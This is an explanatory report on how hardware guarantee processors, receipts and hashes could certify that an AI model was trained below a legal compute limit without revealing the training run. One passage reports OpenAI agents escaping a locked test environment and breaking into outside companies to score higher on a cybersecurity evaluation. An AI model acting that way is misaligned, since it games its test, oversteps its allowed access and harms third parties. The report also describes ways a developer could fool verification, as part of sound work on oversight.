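# Proving how much compute trained an AI model without revealing the training run

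## The short claim and why regulators and developers want it

A compute claim is a short signed statement about how much computation was used to train an AI model. The usual example is "the model with hash H was trained with fewer than L operations". A developer could give this statement to a regulator, or one government could give it to another, without revealing the training records it is based on. A mechanism that both sides trust checks a detailed record of the training in a protected place and releases only the statement.

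A model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. The developer starts with random weights. Many chips then work together to pass batches of data through the model, measure the error, and shift the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating these steps thousands or millions of times. This process is called a training run. Developers usually follow it with fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, or with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights towards outputs that earn a high score.

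The "operations" in the claim are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on a chip, such as one multiplication. L is a limit, normally a figure from a law or an agreement. If one data-centre chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 100,000 such chips need about 29 days to reach 10²⁶, the number in California's law. The claim gives only a ceiling, by design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same sentence as its example of a fact that a developer could prove while hiding the exact total.

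The hash ties the sentence to one model. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing any weight gives a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the weights. The digital signature is made with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact text. The signature doesn't show that the text is true, so a claim signed by the developer itself is only a more durable record of the developer's word. Whether the signature is good evidence for the claim depends on who or what holds the secret key and what the holder checked before signing.

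In computer security, the prover makes a claim and the verifier has to be convinced of it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes a prover that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. This is a reasonable picture of a large company or a state, and it means the verifier cannot assume the prover will behave well.

### The laws that count operations

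Several laws use training compute as a trigger for extra duties. Among them, the European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold for its most demanding tier. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can amend that number. It can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on other criteria, so proving that a model stayed under 10²⁵ would remove the presumption but not rule out the classification. Commission guidance uses a much lower figure, 10²³, to help determine which models count as general-purpose at all.

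California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since 1 January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) reports that the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill gives the same figure. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that a "large frontier developer" must also have had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year, counting its affiliates. The law covers developers still training such a model, before there are finished weights to hash.

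New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, it also had a trigger of 10²⁶ operations, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. In March 2026 she signed an amendment that brought some key definitions into line with California's, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the compute test for a "large frontier developer" with the $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Compute alone therefore no longer determines which companies are in that category.

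Illinois has also enacted a frontier safety law. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the sponsors of the Illinois, New York and California laws rank the three as the strongest state laws of their kind but give no compute figure for any of them.

The United States no longer has a federal threshold in force. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required developers to report any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

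These differences affect the choice of L. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is above the European threshold but below the Californian one, so a claim with L set at 10²⁶ would be useful in California but nearly useless in Europe.

### What a full inspection would expose

An inspector could in principle check how much compute a training run used by reading a full record of it. In the scheme Shavit describes, the developer keeps a transcript of each run containing the training data, the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment to the weights) and copies of the weights from intermediate stages. Anyone who obtained that transcript would have the model and most of what they needed to build the next one.

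A leak of the weights would do the most damage. Anyone who has them can run the model without paying for the training, and Shavit points out that people can copy weights undetectably and run them on consumer graphics cards. Penalizing a careless inspector afterwards would not undo the leak. The data mixture (how much code, how much scientific text, what the developer threw out) and the architecture (the layout of the network) are the recipe for the model, which a developer works out through expensive trial and error. Training data can also contain personal information about people who have no part in the dispute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses this concern alongside trade secrets and state secrets.

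Even the exact amount of training compute can reveal some sensitive information. Baker and colleagues note that training compute is a function of the architecture and the training data, so a rival who knows the total and something about one of these can narrow down the other. Comparing the total with the model's public test scores also shows how efficiently the developer turns compute into ability. The claim therefore gives an upper limit, "fewer than L", instead of the run's exact total.

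A company that faces its own regulator has the milder form of this problem. The regulator does not build competing models, and a government can punish an official who leaks. It can also impose civil and criminal penalties on a company that lies, and Shavit observes that regulators often make companies keep records that prove compliance, as they do with financial transactions. Companies may still worry about their trade secrets, as O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge, and every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. Even so, a confidential audit could probably do the job in most domestic cases. There the short claim would be a convenience, perhaps a large one. (The European Commission's dealings with American developers are somewhere in between, since the regulator and the company answer to different governments.)

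When rival states check each other's AI training, the verifier is also a competitor. Petrie and colleagues argue that the transparency needed for ordinary mutual inspection could compromise national security and speed up the transfer of technology between the states, which would make the race worse. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls this difficulty a "transparency-security tradeoff" and describes it as most acute where even basic facts, such as the location of computers or their total capacity, could reveal something strategic. Yet rival states also have the most reason to insist on checking, because a government that holds back while its rival secretly continues may end up at a lasting disadvantage, and no court above both of them could remedy it.

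Arms control offers a partial precedent. Shavit cites the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors make random checks of its missiles in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits. But an inspector who reads a file of weights might leave with a copy, which missile inspectors could not do. The case for using the short claim between states rests largely on this difference.

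### How the idea developed

Shavit's 2023 paper set out the first detailed framework of this kind. Firmware on AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory, and the developer would store the training transcripts. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and test whether retraining from a transcript would have produced the logged snapshot. Governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could train on unrecorded hardware. The framework was meant to establish whether a given owner's chips had taken part in any forbidden run, which is a broader question than the short claim addresses. Shavit presented the paper as a high-level design with a list of unsolved problems, and much of the later work has been an attempt to solve or avoid them.

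In August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed a design called flexHEG in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. It would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, openly auditable processor that would monitor the chip's inputs and outputs. The first possible use they listed was limiting the total FLOP of a training run. They offered the device as a substitute for the trusted third party that international agreements generally lack. They also reported an effort to build a prototype from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, though they did not intend it to meet the full security requirements.

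In April 2025, the same four authors began a three-part series, commissioned by ARIA, the British government's advanced research agency, that contains the short claim in nearly its present form. The series also explains why they moved away from the original vision of David Dalrymple, one of the four, in which the chips would enforce agreed rules entirely by themselves and send no information to anybody. They came to think this was infeasible, at least for early versions, because a chip cannot observe malicious intent, many safety properties have no definition precise enough for a machine to apply, and nobody could justify that much trust in a device before it had been widely used. They therefore focused much more on arrangements in which the owner chooses, or is compelled by a government, to send out a minimum of information. The short claim is partly a product of that compromise. It reveals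 very little, and a person or institution outside the chip decides how to respond.

Baker and colleagues followed in July 2025 with a working paper from RAND, the American research institute, which had not yet gone through formal peer review. They divided the problem into checking claims about a declared training run and gaining assurance that no undeclared run took place. They described six largely independent ways of checking, from security features inside chips to programmes for whistleblowers. Drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews, they found a solution that was plausible in theory for every implementation problem they had identified, but they expected that a determined cheat could get around the technical methods until research had made substantial progress.

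### Demand in 2026

Interest rose sharply in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced a pause in the company's training, and later said it might be necessary to pace development so that society could adapt. In this prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but a laboratory that slows down alone loses ground, and without verification none can tell whether the others have slowed.

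A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives were among the signatories (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By early August, 1,324 people had signed, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026). They asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI systems take over more of AI research. The letter asked for preparation of these tools, not for an immediate slowdown (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). On 3 September, Bores and colleagues went further and called on the laboratories to immediately set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify independently.

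This does not show demand for compute claims in particular. Neither the letter's core request nor the legislators' statement mentions a compute ceiling. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo's reply to the letter, gives three examples of claims worth proving: that certain chips are only running finished models, that the model on them has passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo is a hardware firm that builds verification systems, so it has an interest in the matter. Its examples do not include total training compute, but it says the list is not definitive and that it needs companies and governments to say which claims matter most. A compute ceiling has one practical advantage over the alternatives, because legislators have already specified the numbers.

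No regulator is known to accept a privacy-preserving compute claim today. The existing rules depend on self-reporting. A provider whose model reaches the European threshold, or is expected to, must notify the Commission within two weeks and supply its own estimate of the compute and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found self-reporting requirements in the European, American and Chinese measures it surveyed, and judged that self-reporting does not replace external verification. Amodo's recomputation system is still a pilot. For now, a developer that stays below the European threshold, or says it does, sends no notification, and the Commission has no signed claim it can use to check whether the developer should have sent one.

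## Reducing a training record to one claim

To produce the signed claim that the Commission lacks, a device has to reduce a very large record to one line. Petrie and colleagues roughly sketch a way to do this in an appendix to the first part of their 2025 series. Each device that works on the model issues a receipt for its share of the work, and other devices combine the receipts into a total. One device then replaces the total with an upper limit and signs that statement, which is the only one to leave the building. Petrie and colleagues write that they are not entirely confident that all of the mechanisms would be practical.

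The devices are guarantee processors, the auditable second chips of the flexHEG design.

### From receipts to a bound

Petrie and colleagues treat every computing job as a process that turns input data into different output data. Training, for example, turns random weights and a dataset into adjusted weights. A receipt is a signed record of one job's inputs, what the device did to them, the outputs, and how many operations this took. The output may be a finished model or something intermediate, such as a gradient (the calculated direction in which to adjust the weights). When a device passes an output to another device, it sends the receipt too, so the next device has a record of the work that produced its inputs.

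The published example uses only letters, but numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose that devices A, B and C contribute 4 × 10²⁵, 3 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to a result K, the finished weights of a model. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one chip would take more than 3,000 years to do A's share, so each letter has to stand for a hall full of chips, after the processors there have combined their receipts. With 40,000 chips in A, 30,000 in B and 15,000 in C, the run would take about 29 days.

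The receipts leave out the most valuable material, which is the training text, the values of the weights and the intermediate numbers. A receipt can carry a hash of each data file instead, which would let the developer prove to an auditor later which data it used. The receipts are still sensitive because they describe what each device did to each block of data, which is close to an outline of the model's architecture. The counts also show how the developer divided the work.

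Next, a guarantee processor checks the signatures, confirms that the receipts all refer to K, and adds the counts. It signs a new receipt for the total, 8.5 × 10²⁵. This step drops the identity and number of the devices, the share that each contributed, the hashes of the data and the description of the method. (The addition is harder in a real cluster, where partial results pass back and forth between chips and the same work could enter the sum twice.)

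The total also depends on having all the receipts. Without C's, the sum would be 7 × 10²⁵, and the developer would appear to have complied with a limit of 8 × 10²⁵. Sending each receipt with its result is a partial defence, since a missing receipt would then be noticeable. Baker and colleagues seek a stronger defence in a similar scheme, in which the AI chips themselves sign "workload certificates". They suggest that secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved firmware, might stop a prover from deleting a certificate or avoiding making one. A limited version of such certificates already exists as open-source software. Baker and colleagues still think it would be difficult to recognize which data in a chip's memory are a model's weights, since a developer could disguise them.

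The processor then compares the total with the limit. Since 8.5 × 10²⁵ is below 10²⁶, it can replace the total with the statement "K was produced with fewer than 10²⁶ operations". The verifier cannot tell from this whether K took 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a thousandth of that. The gap between the total and the limit also leaves room for measuring error. Here, the statement stays true as long as the devices missed less than 15% of the operations.

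The proof has to add the halls' exact figures before comparing the total with the limit. If each hall rounded up its own figure and released "fewer than 5 × 10²⁵", "fewer than 4 × 10²⁵" and "fewer than 2 × 10²⁵", the verifier could conclude only that K took fewer than 1.1 × 10²⁶. The developer would then be unable to prove a lower limit, even though the true total was below it.

Reducing the record saves storage as well as protecting privacy. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that descriptions of the small programs running on one AI chip amount to about 10 kilobytes a second. For 100,000 chips, this is a gigabyte a second, or roughly 2.5 petabytes over 29 days. A running tally needs only an identifier and a count for each chip. These take 28 bytes in the paper's format, or less than 3 megabytes for the whole cluster. The final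 certificate would fit in a few hundred bytes.

The developer must keep the detailed records after issuing the claim. Suppose it fine-tunes K with another 10²⁵ operations. The new model's total is 9.5 × 10²⁵, still under the limit. But adding 10²⁵ to "fewer than 10²⁶" gives only "fewer than 1.1 × 10²⁶", so the short claim about K doesn't help prove the same claim about the new model. In Petrie and Aarne's design, results can therefore leave the system with a signed certificate that contains the detailed log, which lets someone combine several results later without counting shared work twice. The short certificate is derived from this long one, and a developer that gave the long one to the verifier would reveal much of the detail that the reduction had removed.

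### What the certificate has to contain

A verifier that receives the sentence about K still has to know which file K is, how the devices counted compute and who signed. The table lists the fields a usable certificate would need. The hash, statement, limit and signature come from published proposals. The other fields are inferred from the ways such a claim could mislead.

| Field | Entry in the example | Basis |
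|---|---|---|
| Model hash | H, computed from the weights of K | Published proposals |
| Yes-or-no statement | The total is below the limit: yes | Published proposals |
| Limit | 10²⁶ operations | Published proposals |
| Version of the counting rule | The program that applied California's definition | Inferred |
| Time | Date and hour of signing | Inferred from similar claims about devices |
| Fresh challenge | A random number from the verifier | Inferred from a related check |
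| Signature | Made with the signing device's secret key | Published proposals |

The hash replaces the letter K with a fingerprint of one particular set of weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), a paper on cryptographic proofs of test scores, includes a check of this hash when the model is in use, because customers want to know that they are using the model that earned the score. A regulator has the same interest, since without the hash it might hold a true claim about a model that nobody uses.

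The yes-or-no form goes back to August 2024, when Petrie and colleagues described a receipt showing that a model's total "does or does not exceed some threshold". The example in the 2025 series covers only the favourable answer. The difference may be small in practice, because a prover that controls what it discloses is unlikely to send signed evidence of its own violation, so the verifier would receive either a favourable answer or nothing. Baker and colleagues observe that an agreement can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does, or can treat the refusal itself as a breach. A short certificate needs such a rule, since otherwise the prover could withhold it without consequence.

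A limit means little without a definition of what counts towards it. California's law includes integer operations and later fine-tuning, but another law or treaty might not. Petrie and Aarne also mention several ways a device could measure its own compute: reading the chip's performance counters, scanning the code it ran, or estimating from its power use. These methods may give different totals. The counting program may also change, since the flexHEG design allows regular firmware updates, perhaps every three months. Two certificates with the same limit could therefore be based on different ways of counting. A hash of the counting program would identify which version was used, and the verifier could also read the program, because the design calls for open-source software.

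The time is not very important here, because the number of operations behind a fixed set of weights never changes, and further training would produce new weights with a new hash. A date becomes useful if someone later finds a flaw in the firmware or extracts a signing key, because the verifier must then decide which old certificates to trust. A thief with the key could write any date, so the verifier should also keep its own log of when each certificate arrived. Petrie and Aarne make accurate timekeeping a design requirement, but for time-dependent guarantees in general.

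To prevent an old certificate from being reused, the verifier sends a fresh challenge, a random number that the device copies into the text before signing. Nobody could have known the number earlier, so the signature must be newer than the request. Baker and colleagues propose something similar for checking a training run itself, in which the results of a computation would depend on a value from the verifier and so could not be older than that value. Reuse would do little harm for a claim about K, because the old certificate remains true, but it could do a great deal of harm for a claim about devices, because last year's certificate of good behaviour doesn't cover what they have done since.

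O'Gara and colleagues specify that the device generates its own pair of signing keys and that outsiders receive the public key before any measurements begin. This makes it harder for a prover to invent a key afterwards and pass it off as the device's. But the verifier sees only the last signature in the chain, and has to trust that the final processor checked all the earlier ones properly. The full record might have let the verifier notice a faulty device in the middle of the chain, but with only the short claim, one compromised processor at the end can make a false statement look genuine.

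### Other claims from the same records

The same reduction works for claims about things other than operations. For a ceiling on training data, Petrie and colleagues would have the devices track how much data went into each intermediate result, much as they track computation, and release only that the amount is below a limit. The counting rule would again need care, and must specify whether repeats count, because a plain sum would be larger than the dataset if halls A and B both read the same documents or if the developer went through its dataset twice.

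Another claim in the appendix is that a set of devices has complied with ruleset Y up to time X. For this claim, the processors combine yes-or-no answers instead of adding numbers. The answer is yes if A, B and C all complied, and no if any of them did not. The verifier learns nothing about the work, not even whether the devices trained a model or stood idle. But the claim covers everything the devices did, not only the history of one model, so it requires a record with no gaps. It should also name the version of Y, because compliance means little if the prover and the verifier have different versions in mind.

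Similarly, a device can measure how long signals take to travel between it and a landmark in a known place, then release only the fact that it is inside a permitted area. Petrie and colleagues also apply the idea to tests of a finished model. The tester supplies a secret test, the developer supplies secret weights, and the processor releases a pass or a fail without showing either party the other's material. Ammann and Dalrymple give similar examples in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, including proof that a developer trained a model with particular safeguards on its data. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, extend this to government and military data centres, which might have no connection to outside networks and send out only short statements of compliance. However, each further claim about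 the same model narrows the possibilities for what the earlier ones left hidden.

A device that can privately check whether a training run stays within a limit can also enforce that limit. In the 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues describe a processor that blocks any operation that would take a training run over the limit. The owner would not need to report anything, and even a developer indifferent to punishment could not break the rule. They expected the software for enforcement to be harder to write than the software for proving compliance, because whoever writes the rule has to anticipate every workload that anyone might run. A developer that only has to prove compliance can arrange its work to make the proof easy to produce.

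### When a program cannot reach the answer

All these claims depend on a program being able to get from the receipts to the claim without anyone's judgement. For a compute limit, that last step is trivial. Once the devices have a total, the program only has to compare that total, 8.5 × 10²⁵, with the limit of 10²⁶, and both sides can read the program in advance and agree on what it will return.

Other claims are harder to compute. Petrie and colleagues think receipts might in principle show whether a developer used reinforcement learning. They consider it an open problem to verify in practice that a developer trained a model to follow a particular "constitution" (a written set of principles for its behaviour), especially if the details must stay private.

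Other programs always return an answer, but it is sometimes wrong. Petrie and Aarne discuss software that infers the type of workload from clock cycles, power use and the traffic between chips, and a language model that reads the logs locally so that nothing leaves the site. If such software flags an honest run, the developer may have to choose between remaining under suspicion and revealing what it was doing. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead build a small, harmless workload that sets off the same false alarm. A dishonest developer could keep adjusting a forbidden run until the software passed it. Hiding how the software works would make this harder, but some agreements rely on both sides being able to inspect it, and a hostile state might well discover the details anyway.

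Developers can make the automatic step easier if they accept some constraints. In one of Petrie and Aarne's options, developers can use the chips only through an approved software framework. If the framework requires them to enter their model's architecture at the start, checking a limit on the model's size becomes trivial. But developers must then adapt their way of working to what the framework permits.

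The claim "the model is safe" clearly fails the condition. Aarne and Petrie call safety "a broad and nebulous concept" and note that states disagree about whether it includes matters such as bias and misinformation. Even if safety means only that humans will not lose control of the model, somebody has to turn that into something a machine can test. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring a minimum amount of computing to supervise each model in use, or a passing score on a test for deceptive behaviour. These claims are checkable because they are narrower, but a developer could use the required amount of computing for supervision and still have a dangerous model.

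Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a technical rule serves its policy aim from whether a party obeyed it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists translating governance goals into requirements among the field's unsolved problems. A compute ceiling is one such translation, since it uses a number as a proxy for some idea of a model powerful enough to need oversight.

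Petrie and colleagues propose using a human inspector when no program can do the check. The verifier's representative reads the low-level receipts in a controlled room and can take away only what they remember. The prover's staff watch to make sure the visitor doesn't look for unrelated information. Nuclear arms control provides a precedent. Baker and colleagues note that its inspectors have worked with host-country escorts for decades. They also describe precautions for visitors operating a secure computing site, which would make sense here too: the prover could check people for storage devices as they leave, supervise what appears on the screens, and block radio signals. Bribery would remain a risk, but a developer already runs that risk with its own data centre staff.

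The visit exposes roughly everything that the earlier steps removed after the receipts were written. The visitor could easily remember that K took 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations on 85,000 chips over 29 days, and an experienced engineer might also leave with a fair idea of the architecture. The weights would stay private, because the receipts need not contain them and nobody can memorize a file of weights. The exposure matters most between rival states, since the visitor would learn some of the information that the short claim was meant to protect. Petrie and Aarne also warn that manual audits of detailed logs could take skilled engineers a lot of time, particularly when developers use very different architectures.

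Petrie and Aarne suggest ways to limit the exposure. The developer could keep the logs on site, like an aircraft's black box, and open them only after an incident. Or a regulator could gain access after a fixed delay, when the secrets would be worth less. With a delay, though, the model might be in use for months before anyone checked a claim about its safety.

Receipts also probably would not settle whether a model is safe, even for a patient inspector. They show how a developer made the model, but a list of operations and hashes contains little about how it behaves. The partly manual, interactive tests that Aarne and Petrie suggest seem better suited to that question. The inspector would question the model and observe its responses without learning the technical details of how it works. This might even reveal less of the developer's confidential information than reading the receipts would.

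Supervised access may be necessary for simple compute limits too. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was an attempt to cheat, a stray particle flipping a bit in memory, or a mistake in the checking software. If the processor cannot produce the certificate for K because one receipt from hall B has a bad signature, nobody can find out why from the short claim alone. Somebody has to look at the receipts, and an honest developer then loses some privacy because of a hardware fault.

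Petrie and colleagues suggest that the visitor could one day be an AI agent. Unlike a person, an agent could work inside the protected environment and release only its conclusion, in the same short certificate, with much stronger guarantees that nothing else would leave. Both sides would first have to agree on an agent whose judgement they trusted, which is much harder than agreeing on a program that compares two numbers.

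## Tying the claim to one model with a hash

The hash is the only field in the certificate that identifies K. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte hash however large the model is. There are far more possible files than 32-byte strings, so some files must share a hash, but nobody has a practical way to find two that do.

A dishonest developer would want two models with the same hash, one trained with little compute to show the regulator and a powerful one to use. The best known general method for finding such a pair is to hash different files until two results match, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. Even if each attempt took a single operation, this would be more than three trillion times California's threshold. Finding a second file that matches somebody else's hash would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

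The hash contains no information about the training run that produced the file. A developer could hash the weights from a run far above the limit, and the hash would still be valid. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for auditing work done by cloud providers, which checks the stored data and the computation separately. Matching hashes show that nobody has altered the stored data. A protected device must then repeat part of the computation to check that the provider did it honestly. Likewise, in the certificate for K, all the evidence for the number of operations comes from the receipts, and the hash only identifies the model to which that number applies.

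### Hashing a model in pieces

During training, each chip may hold only a part of the weights, known as a shard. To hash the model as a single file, the developer would first have to gather all the shards in one place. A Merkle tree, or hash tree, avoids this. Each guarantee processor hashes its own shard, and the processors then combine the hashes in pairs until only one is left, the root. Suppose there are four shards, W₁ to W₄. H is the hash function, and the bar means joining two strings end to end:

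- h₁ = H(W₁), h₂ = H(W₂), h₃ = H(W₃), h₄ = H(W₄)
- h₁₂ = H(h₁ | h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ | h₄)
- root = H(h₁₂ | h₃₄)

The root goes into the certificate as the model hash. If an auditor wants to check W₃, the developer supplies that shard, h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor hashes W₃ to get h₃, joins it to h₄ and hashes again to get h₃₄, then joins h₁₂ to h₃₄ and hashes once more. If the result equals the root, W₃ is the third shard of the certified model, because changing one number in it would change h₃ and every hash above it. The auditor does not see the other three shards during this check.

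The check needs one extra hash for each level of the tree, so a model cut into about a million shards needs only 20, or 640 bytes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property to check a model's answers. The provider commits to a record of the calculation, then reveals a few randomly chosen entries. AFTUNE uses a single-level tree, in which the chips hash chunks of the data in parallel and one final hash covers all the results. This is simple and fast, but checking one chunk requires the hashes of all the others.

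The two sides must also agree on the number and order of the shards. Otherwise a developer that moved K from 1,000 chips to 2,000 would get a different root for the same weights.

### Adding the training history

A tree can cover the training run as well as the finished weights. Berghoff (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, proposed this in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* as a defence against attackers who slip harmful examples into the training data. The leaves describe the network and the training method, including the random seeds and hyperparameters, and contain a hash of every training item. For each checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), they also contain the weights, the number of training steps so far, and a list of the items used between that checkpoint and the next. The developer signs the root.

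Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint every thousand steps, and a verifier wants to check the second thousand. The developer hands over the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 and the training items used between them. The verifier checks these against the signed root, then repeats the thousand steps and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Each stretch starts from the final weights of the previous one, so an unbroken chain of correct stretches connects K to its random starting weights.

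*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype, AICert, that also covers the software. A Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers, records hashes of the firmware and system files, then binds the training code and data to the resulting weights. The prototype works only for fine-tuning and had not yet been independently audited when the paper was written.

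For a compute claim, the weak point of Berghoff's scheme is the step count. He notes that a developer could record an ordinary number of steps for one stretch of training while running many more, and that only repeating that stretch would reveal the false count. The hashes would still match, because the false count was already in the account the developer signed.

Sending hashes during the run makes a false account harder to construct, because the developer must commit to the early checkpoints before it knows how the run will end. In AFTUNE, the provider sends the client hashes during fine-tuning, and ideally the client chooses what to check only after receiving all of them. This added 11–28% to the training time of a model with 14 billion parameters (individual weights), and 18–36% for one with 8 billion. Most of the extra time went on hashing. AFTUNE also hashes intermediate results at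 every step, so a history with only occasional checkpoints should add much less time.

### When a plain hash reveals too much

The certificate can help a thief prove to a buyer that a stolen copy of K is genuine, because the buyer can hash the file and compare the result with the certificate. A rival government could use the certificate in the same way to confirm that its spies had stolen the right model.

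Training data has a similar problem. Under Berghoff's scheme, the verifier receives the hash of every training item. He writes that hashes from the intermediate levels of the tree leak no information about the data, but hashes of single items are safe only if the verifier cannot guess the items. Someone with a book in exactly the form the developer stored it could hash the text and search the list for a match.

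A randomised commitment prevents this. The developer picks a long random number r, keeps it secret, and publishes C = H(r | W) instead of H(W), where W is the weights or the root of their tree. Someone with a leaked copy of W cannot compute C without r, and a 256-bit r has too many possible values to guess. The developer is still tied to one model, because finding another r and W that give the same C is as hard as finding two files with the same hash. To open the commitment, the developer reveals r and W to the checker, or gives both to a protected device that reports only whether they match C. If r becomes public, C protects no better than a plain hash. In a tree, each leaf needs its own random number, because an auditor who checks W₃ also receives the hash of W₄.

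The better kind depends on whether the weights are secret. *Sable* (2026), a system for proving that a given model produced a given output, uses a public registry that lists a commitment to each model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and recompute the commitment, so nobody has to trust the registry. Closed weights need a commitment that hides them, which the system does not yet have.

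Randomising has drawbacks. If the developer picks a new r for each certificate, a regulator cannot tell that two certificates concern the same model, so the rules should require one r per model. If the developer loses r, nobody can match the certificate to a model.

### Altered and derived models

Developers often make changes that leave a model's behaviour almost the same but give it a new hash. They fine-tune the model, merge it with another by averaging their weights, or quantise it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash. A file in the common safetensors format begins with a header that lists the name, type and position of each block of weights, so renaming one block changes the file's hash.

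In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) compared a compressed copy of Mistral 7B, with roughly 4 bits per weight, against the 16-bit original. On a scale where 1 means the weights point in exactly the same direction, the two scored 0.998, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Yet their hashes are unrelated, so a certificate for the original would not cover the copy. A dishonest developer could also compress a model from a forbidden run in this way and present the result as new. A regulator should therefore treat a model with an unknown hash as having an unknown history, rather than assume it was trained from scratch.

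A standard format solves the problem of different file types. Both sides would convert the model to the same layout before hashing, with a fixed order, names and number format. Berghoff likewise calls for a standardised list of contents and tree structure. A standard format does not help with quantisation, which changes the numbers themselves, but quantisation can be exactly repeatable. In *Sable*, anyone with the original weights and the published quantisation program can recompute the commitment for the quantised model. For a closed model, a protected device could do the same and sign a statement that the model with the new hash was quantised from the model with the old one.

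Fine-tuning and merging require a fuller signed claim that includes the parent's hash, the child's hash, the process that turned one into the other, and the number of operations. Such a claim would do for whole models what the receipts of Petrie and colleagues do for the parts of a single run.

A merger shows why the claim needs more than a running total. Suppose the developer makes two versions of K, which took 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations. It spends another 0.4 × 10²⁵ on a version for programming and 0.6 × 10²⁵ on one for medicine, so their totals are 8.9 × 10²⁵ and 9.1 × 10²⁵. It then merges them. Adding the two totals gives 1.8 × 10²⁶, far above a limit of 10²⁶. But this counts K's own training twice, and the correct figure is 9.5 × 10²⁵, plus a negligible amount for the averaging. The device can notice the overlap only if each claim identifies K as the parent and gives K's count separately.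 (Whether a particular law counts every one of these operations is another matter.)

The claim must also identify the true parent model. A developer could load the weights of a powerful model and declare them to be random starting weights. A device could prevent this by generating the starting weights itself from a recorded seed, and by accepting other weights only if they come with a signed claim of their own. *ZKPROV* (2025) links parent and child cryptographically by having the provider commit to the difference between their weights in each layer and prove that the subtraction is correct. However, anyone can subtract one model from another of the same shape, so a correct subtraction doesn't show how many operations produced the difference.

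Without a signed claim, a verifier can still look for signs that a model derives from a known one. Hugging Face, the main public store of AI models, held 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite a measurement that more than 60% of its models document no parent. Their tool compares samples of a model's weights with those of 37 known base models. In a test on 15 real models, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find, and it made no false matches in 107 difficult comparisons. It also estimated the mixing proportions of one merged model to within 0.011. The test was small, and the tool cannot detect distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of another. Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim that it would withstand every deliberate disguise.

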